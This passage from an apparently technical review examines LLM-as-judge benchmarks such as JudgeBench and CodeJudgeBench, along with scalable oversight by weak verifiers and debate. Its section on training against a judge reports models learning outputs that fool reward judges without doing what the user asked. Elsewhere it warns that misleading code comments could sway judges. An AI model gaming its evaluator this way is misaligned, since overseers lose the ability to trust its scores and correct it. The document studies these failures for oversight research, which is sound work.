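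Gemini 3.1 Pro has the higher agreement but Claude Opus 4.6 has the higher kappa. With two balanced labels, kappa is twice the agreement minus one, so the same judge should lead on both. One possible explanation is that the agreement figure leaves out pairs on which the judge declared a tie or gave no usable verdict, while kappa counts them as misses. The published numbers would fit if this happened on about 5% of pairs for Gemini and about 2% for Claude. Claude would then have picked the correct answer on about 94% of all pairs and Gemini on about 92%. Either way, the difference is a handful of pairs, too few to say which is the better judge.

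Other results from 2026 also show that the best judges have become much more accurate, including some fairly small ones. Cao and colleagues tested a different set of 21 judges on 154 JudgeBench pairs, each in one order. Kimi-K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was right on 93.5%, and Qwen3.6-27B, with a hundredth as many, was right on 90.9%. The average was 73.2%, and the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored 48.1%, about chance. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested four fast "System-1" decision models as possible replacements for LLM judges. Averaged over both orders, they were right on 81.1% to 84.6% of the GPT-4o pairs. On a second set of 270 pairs, which Tan and colleagues had generated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they were right on only 73.7% to 78.3%.

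Small judges remain sensitive to the order of the answers. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters changed their choice on 32% to 50% of JudgeBench pairs when the two answers swapped places, compared with 17% to 38% on MT-Bench. Qwen3 8B changed its choice on 37% of JudgeBench pairs, the same rate that Norman and colleagues found.

On a subset of 100 pairs, repeating the comparison in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed 19 to 47, depending on the judge. A developer who checks only whether a judge gives the same verdict when a comparison is repeated could therefore mistake a strong position bias for reliability.

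### Why kappa is higher than on MT-Bench

The strongest judges have a much higher kappa on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, although JudgeBench has harder questions, because the two benchmarks use different kinds of labels. MT-Bench uses human preferences, and the humans agreed with each other only 63% of the time when ties counted. If chance agreement is one third, that is a kappa of about 0.45. A judge with a kappa of 0.51 agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, so a better judge could score only a little higher. JudgeBench uses verified labels, so a perfect judge could reach a kappa of 1 if the answer keys had no mistakes.

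This is why MT-Bench barely shows progress between models. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.49 to 0.61 on JudgeBench but stayed between 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench. Weaker judges do better on MT-Bench than on JudgeBench. For example, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, with a kappa of 0.28.

Norman and colleagues also make a broader claim about kappa, which their numbers don't support. They report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, and attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third, since there are three possible labels (A, B and tie). But their own formula gives

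(0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.78

To bring kappa down to 0.48, chance agreement would have to be 0.71.

The more likely cause is that the two figures cover different comparisons. Norman and colleagues state that their percent agreement leaves out comparisons that the human called a tie, but kappa apparently includes them. Ties are common in MT-Bench, making up 87 of the 400 comparisons (22%) sampled in *To Jev or Not to Jev*. A judge that never declares a tie and agrees with the human on 85% of the comparisons the human didn't call a tie would agree on 0.85 × 0.78, or 66%, of all comparisons. If the judge and the humans each pick A and B equally often, chance agreement is 39% and kappa is (0.66 − 0.39)/(1 − 0.39), or about 0.45. A judge that also recognised some of the ties would have a slightly higher kappa, close to the published values.

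On the comparisons without ties, 85% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.70. Chance correction therefore accounts for about 15 points of the nearly 40-point gap between agreement and kappa. Most of the remaining 22 points come from ties, where people call two answers equally good but the judge picks a winner. It's still sensible to report kappa, but the gap doesn't show that most of a judge's apparent skill is luck.

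An experiment by Cao and colleagues also suggests that human-preference labels and correctness labels reflect different things. They tried to predict each label from a judge's comparisons on their 87 attributes, with weights fitted to training labels. On average, these predictions were 16.5 points more accurate than the judges' own overall verdicts on MT-Bench, but 2.4 points less accurate on JudgeBench. With Kimi-K3 as the judge, the JudgeBench verdicts were 93.5% accurate and the predictions 80.5%. Human preferences may be largely a weighted sum of visible qualities, while the correct answer to a hard problem has to be worked out. The evidence for this is limited because JudgeBench supplied only 463 pairs for fitting the 87 weights, against 2,317 for MT-Bench, and because a judge's tie on MT-Bench counted as an error, which lowered the verdict accuracy used for comparison.

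### Harder pairs from stronger models

The best judges now easily spot GPT-4o's mistakes, so later benchmarks use answers written by newer models. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies much the same method to 1,055 programming-contest problems. Models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote solutions, repaired faulty programs and predicted the correct outputs for test inputs. This produced 5,352 pairs, compared with 42 coding pairs in JudgeBench. Each judge saw each pair in both orders, and its score is the average of the two, so random guessing would score 50%.

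All the judges that Jiang and colleagues compared were substantially less accurate on these pairs than on coding pairs from earlier benchmarks. They report that Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect on JudgeBench, but their comparison covered only coding problems. Norman and colleagues measured a lower accuracy of 83.8% for the same model, with its reasoning capped at 128 tokens.

Reasoning mattered more than size or special training. Qwen3 8B, a small reasoning model, beat judges of up to 70 billion parameters that had been trained specifically for the task. The same model did poorly in Norman and colleagues' test, where they had switched its reasoning off. Difficulty also varied with which model wrote the code. Jiang and colleagues rated each pair's difficulty by how many of the strongest judges got it right. Among pairs of newly written programs, 53% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro counted as hard,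 but only 22% of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of this gap may come from differences in the problems, since each model's pairs come from the problems on which that model was inconsistent.

Even good judges of code can be swayed by things that don't affect whether it works. In the version of their paper published in July, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered the pairs in several ways and found that all 26 judges were sensitive to changes such as the order of the answers, the names of variables and misleading comments. Misleading comments are the most worrying for training, because a model rewarded by such a judge could learn to write comments that make faulty code look correct. JudgeBench can't measure how well a judge would resist this, because its wrong answers are mistakes rather than attempts to fool a judge.

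## Experiments on task difficulty, and what they imply for overseeing stronger models

LLM judges would be most useful on work that people can't easily check, but the judge may not be able to do that work itself. It could still judge the work well if recognising a right answer takes less ability than finding one. JudgeBench tested this on a small scale.

### Solving and judging the same questions

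Tan and colleagues had four models answer the JudgeBench questions and compared each model's score with its score as a judge of the answer pairs. The table gives both as percentages.

| Model | Maths, solving | Maths, judging | Coding, solving | Coding, judging | All, solving | All, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 | 54.6 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 | 64.6 | 64.3 |
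| Llama-3.1 405B | 67.9 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.7 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 | 40.3 | 47.1 |

For three of the models, the total scores for judging and solving are within about 2 points of each other, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated. But the gap varies widely by subject. All four models were better at writing a correct program than at picking the correct one of two, by 14 to 38 points. In maths, judging was easier, by 27 points for Gemini but by only one question for Llama. (The published table gives Llama 63.27% for solving maths, which is impossible with 56 questions but matches 62 out of the 98 reasoning questions. The maths and reasoning figures must have been swapped, and the table above corrects this.) A mistake in a calculation is often visible in one line, but a program can look correct and still fail on an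 unusual input.

The close match between the totals is partly an accident of scoring. A solver that guesses on a ten-option exam question is right 10% of the time, while a judge that guesses is right 50% of the time but loses credit for contradictory verdicts. GPT-4o's individual verdicts were right about two-thirds of the time in the later re-test, which no longer matches its 54.6% as a solver. Its solving score was also bound to land in the middle, because it had answered every question in the set correctly at least once and wrongly at least once. With just four models, matching totals also can't show that a model misjudges the same questions it fails to solve.

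*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' verdicts on correctness with those of human annotators, separately for questions that the judge could and couldn't answer. Without a reference answer, the judges agreed closely with the annotators only on questions they could answer themselves. References written by experts largely fixed this. Splitting questions this way also separates easy ones from hard ones, so the split alone doesn't prove that the judge's missing knowledge caused the disagreement. The effect of the references is better evidence, because they supply the answer without making the question easier.

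Judges that can't tell whether an answer is right mostly accept it. *JudgeBoard* (Bi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) had judges assess GPT-4o-mini's answers to competition maths problems one at a time, without a reference answer. On algebra, the best judge, Qwen3 30B, caught 57% of the wrong answers. Llama-3 70B caught 21.5%, and the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, caught 2.2%. About half of the answers were correct, so the smallest model could have reached its overall accuracy of 52% by accepting nearly everything.

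### Pairs made from the judge's own answers

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score as a judge fell from 64.3% on the GPT-4o pairs to 44.8% on Tan and colleagues' second set, which contains Claude's own answers. The second set has a larger share of knowledge questions, but this explains little of the drop, because Claude would still have scored about 64% on the new mix if its score in each category had stayed the same.

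Self-preference can't explain the drop, because Claude wrote both answers in each pair. The more likely cause is that the set contains only questions Claude sometimes gets wrong, and whatever misleads it when it answers may also mislead it when it judges. GPT-4o scored 53.9% on the same pairs, higher than Claude, although it was the weaker judge on the original set. A developer who wants to check a model's uncertain answers may therefore do better with a different model, even a somewhat weaker one. GPT-4o had no such trouble with its own pairs (56.6%). Tan and colleagues attribute this difference to Claude's pairs being harder in general.

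### Can a small reward model rival a large judge?

The most hopeful result for oversight in the JudgeBench paper is that a small reward model scored close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company Skywork trained the model from Llama-3.1 8B, and it scored 62.3%, whereas Llama-3.1 8B prompted as a judge scored 40.9%. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that a specialised verifier trained from a weak model can judge a stronger one.

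Much of the 21-point gap probably comes from consistency. A reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't change its verdict. If Llama-3.1 8B changed its choice on 37% of pairs when the order was swapped, as the similar-sized Qwen3 8B did in later tests, contradictory verdicts would have lowered its score by about 18 points. About 59% of its individual verdicts would then have been right, only 3 points below the reward model. Consistency helps anyone who needs one verdict per pair, but it doesn't mean the reward model is better at detecting mistakes.

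The five reward models' accuracy also varied widely by subject. They scored between 64% and 84% on maths. On the 42 coding pairs, four scored exactly 50%, the same as guessing, and the fifth scored 54.8%.

### Vaguer requests for tool use

JudgeBench contains only hard questions, so it can't show how a judge's performance changes as a task gets harder. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) varied the difficulty. They generated 3,808 office tasks, in areas such as IT support and contract management, in which a model must call the right software tools in the right order. Each task offers 8 to 19 tools, and the correct plan uses two to five of them. Five models wrote plans for an easy, a medium and a hard version of each task, and six judges graded the plans with and without the correct plan as a reference.

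The judges gave each plan four marks of 0, 0.5 or 1, for its choice of tools, the inputs to them, their order, and how much of the request it covered. A program computed the same four marks by comparing the plan with the correct one. Alignment is the closeness of the two sets of marks:

alignment = 100 × (1 − average gap between the judge's mark and the program's)

Alignment fell as requests got harder for every combination of judge and plan-writing model, and it fell about 1.5 times faster without the reference. Verma and colleagues report that, without the reference, alignment on hard requests was between 77% and 82% for all six judges, whatever their size, and they call this a structural ceiling.

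A "hard" request is a vaguer wording of the same task, with the same correct plan. It may therefore allow several sensible plans, while the program still accepts only one. A judge that approves a sensible alternative loses alignment with the program without having made a mistake. However, a human annotator agreed with the program on 92.7% of marks for 120 hard requests, which suggests that ambiguity is not the whole explanation.

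A judge can also score well on alignment without telling good plans from bad. If it gave every plan full marks, its alignment would equal the average mark the plans deserved. The prompt without the reference told judges to give full marks by default, and from the scores, many seem to have done so. Alignment depended far more on which model wrote the plans than on which model judged them. All six judges scored between 69% and 73% on hard plans by the small model SmolLM3 3B and between 83% and 85% on those by Llama-3.3 70B, so the 77–82% band doesn't hold for every plan-writing model. Changing the default mark to 0.5 raised average alignment by 4 to 6 points for the two weakest plan-writers but by at most 1 point for the other three. Verma and colleagues read the small change as evidence that difficulty sets the ceiling for capable models. But the change would also be small if most of the plans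 were nearly right, and a measure of average closeness would then barely distinguish between judges.

The reference didn't always help either. It lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's alignment by 3.9 points and GPT-5.4's by 1.5, mostly because both models marked down plans that used a different but workable order. When Verma and colleagues replaced the reference with the correct plan for an unrelated task, Gemini's alignment on medium and hard requests was exactly the same as with the right one. Gemini seems to have become stricter when given any reference, regardless of its content. QwQ-32B, by contrast, did almost exactly as well with the wrong reference as with none.

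### Difficulty for whom?

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found that whether LLM judges make more mistakes on harder tasks depends on the kind of task. On web-browsing tasks, judges wrongly accepted 12.4% of failed attempts when no other agent had solved the task, but 23% to 26% when at least one other agent had. (An agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions.) One possible reason is that failures on solvable tasks are near misses that look like successes.

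Li predicted the same for software repair but found the opposite. Three judges read 35 coding agents' proposed fixes for 250 real bugs, and the projects' own tests showed which fixes worked. The judges' acceptance of failed fixes fell by 38 to 48 points as the share of other agents that had fixed the bug rose from none to all, perhaps because a judge knows what a correct fix for an easy bug looks like.

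In both settings, however, judges accepted failures more often when they came from stronger agents, which is more troubling for oversight. On the same bugs, judges accepted failed fixes from the more capable half of the coding agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the other half. Li later found the same pattern with eight configurations of a different coding agent. Some of this may come from the tests, which can reject a fix that works, and perhaps do so more often for strong agents. Independent human review of the fixes is still to come.

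This breaks the assumption behind any correction of a judge's scores, which is that its error rates are the same for every model. The correction divides by Youden's J, the gap between the judge's pass rates on correct and wrong answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted about 90% of the median coding agent's working fixes and 66% of its failed ones, so J is about 0.24 and the correction multiplies any change in the judge's leniency by about four. Across the three judges, correcting a new model version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version raised the average error in comparing the two versions from 3.8 points to 19.5.

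Humans and LLM judges also differ in which items they find hard. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared eight human raters with 17 small open models on 1,600 news summaries in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*. They called an item hard if its ratings differed greatly from what a statistical model predicted from the summary's overall quality, each rater's strictness and the aspect being rated. The rank correlation between humans and LLMs was 0.37 for summary quality but only 0.09 for item hardness. With expert raters and only the larger LLMs, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while the correlation for hardness stayed at 0.09.

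The LLMs and humans differed most on whether a summary is consistent with its source, the closest of the four aspects to fact-checking. By this measure, 75% of the consistency items were hard for the LLMs and 51% for the humans, whereas coherence was harder for the humans. The measure treats items with scattered ratings as hard, though scattered ratings aren't always wrong. It is also noisy with so few human raters, which pushes the correlation towards zero. Still, it would be risky to send an LLM judge only the cases that people find easy and assume that it will find them easy too.

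### The argument from weak verifiers

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their evaluators. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two main approaches: having models argue against each other, and having a weak evaluator judge or train a stronger model directly. The second approach depends on how well the evaluator can tell good work from bad.

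Tan and colleagues argue that weak judges could become a bottleneck for further progress, and a small calculation shows how. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on 10% of attempts and makes 50 attempts. At least one is almost certainly right (99.5%), so with a perfect judge the problem is as good as solved. With an imperfect judge, someone who picks at random among the accepted answers gets a right one with probability

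pt / (pt + (1 − p)w)

where p is the model's success rate, and t and w are the judge's pass rates on correct and wrong answers. For a judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash's pass rates on the coding fixes, this is 13%, hardly better than using no judge at all. More attempts don't help, because they add wrong answers to the accepted pile as fast as right ones. If the judge passed only 2% of wrong answers, the figure would be 83%. (This assumes that its errors on different attempts are independent. If it always falls for the same mistake, a persistent model will find that mistake.)

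### What happens when a model trains against a judge

Training is a harder test of a judge than selection, because the model being trained can learn what the judge gets wrong. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on general requests with no single right answer. The study used a fairly strong open model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for the truth, trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, and then trained other models to get high scores from the smaller judges.

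Training failed in a familiar way when the judges gave scores without reasoning first. The small judge's scores rose nearly to the maximum, while the scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Using a larger judge delayed this failure but didn't prevent it.

Liu and colleagues found that reasoning judges had not solved the problem, although the models trained with them also earned very high scores from gpt-oss-120b. When the researchers read the outputs, they saw that one model had learned to write responses that fooled gpt-oss-120b too, without doing what the user had asked. Revising the judge's instructions to target the trick didn't stop it. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge on a public creative-writing benchmark, this 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

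A judge's agreement with trusted labels on a fixed set of answers didn't predict how well it worked as a training signal. Two of the reasoning judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally, scoring 86.0 and 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Models trained with the first judge got high scores only from that judge, while models trained with the second also got high scores from gpt-oss-120b. The difference was that the second judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. JudgeBench and the trivia study both measure agreement on fixed answers, so a high score on either is weak evidence that a judge will work well in training. However, Liu and colleagues' trusted labels came from an LLM judge, and a reward based on verified answers would have been harder to exploit.

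### Stronger judges, references, tests and debate

Oversight depends on how the judge compares with the model it oversees, so rapid improvement in judges may not answer the weak-verifier argument. The 2026 JudgeBench scores show that improvement, but those judges were grading the mistakes of a 2024 model. When judges and coding agents were closer in ability, even GPT-6 Sol, the strictest of Li's three judges, accepted 40% of the median agent's failed fixes. If judges and the models they oversee improve together, the gap between them may not close.

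Reference answers help when someone already knows the correct answer, but perhaps nobody does for work beyond human experts. Another option is to have people label only a small sample and use those labels to correct the judge's scores. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. The savings in practice are even smaller. In Li's coding data, with 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts reduced the uncertainty in comparing two versions by only 5%.

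Executable checks are the strongest remedy where they exist. A test suite runs the program, and the result doesn't depend on how convincing the program looks, so Li could use tests to expose the judges' mistakes. But tests cover only what their writers thought to check, and much of what people want from AI systems, such as sound advice, can't be checked by running a test.

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Across nine sets of questions, judges were more accurate with debate. But the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy a weak baseline.

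The more demanding comparison is with a judge that answers the question alone. Debate clearly beat this when the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see. It gave little or no advantage when everyone had the same information and the judge was merely less able, which is closer to the situation oversight has to deal with. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judges had more practice at answering questions than at weighing debates, and that training them to judge debates might help. *JudgeBoard* offers some support for discussion among judges. Bi and colleagues found that several copies of Qwen3 14B, debating whether a maths answer was right, were about 2 points more accurate than the best single larger model.

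Kenton and colleagues also let the stronger model choose which answer to defend. In consultancy, the judge was as likely to believe the model when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one, so training the model on those verdicts would reinforce its mistakes. In debate, the judge caught many more of the wrong choices. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

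Kenton and colleagues did not train the debaters in their experiments to win debates. The theory behind debate predicts accurate verdicts only after such training, with the weak judge's decisions as the reward. But Liu and colleagues' models learned to fool their judges under this kind of training.
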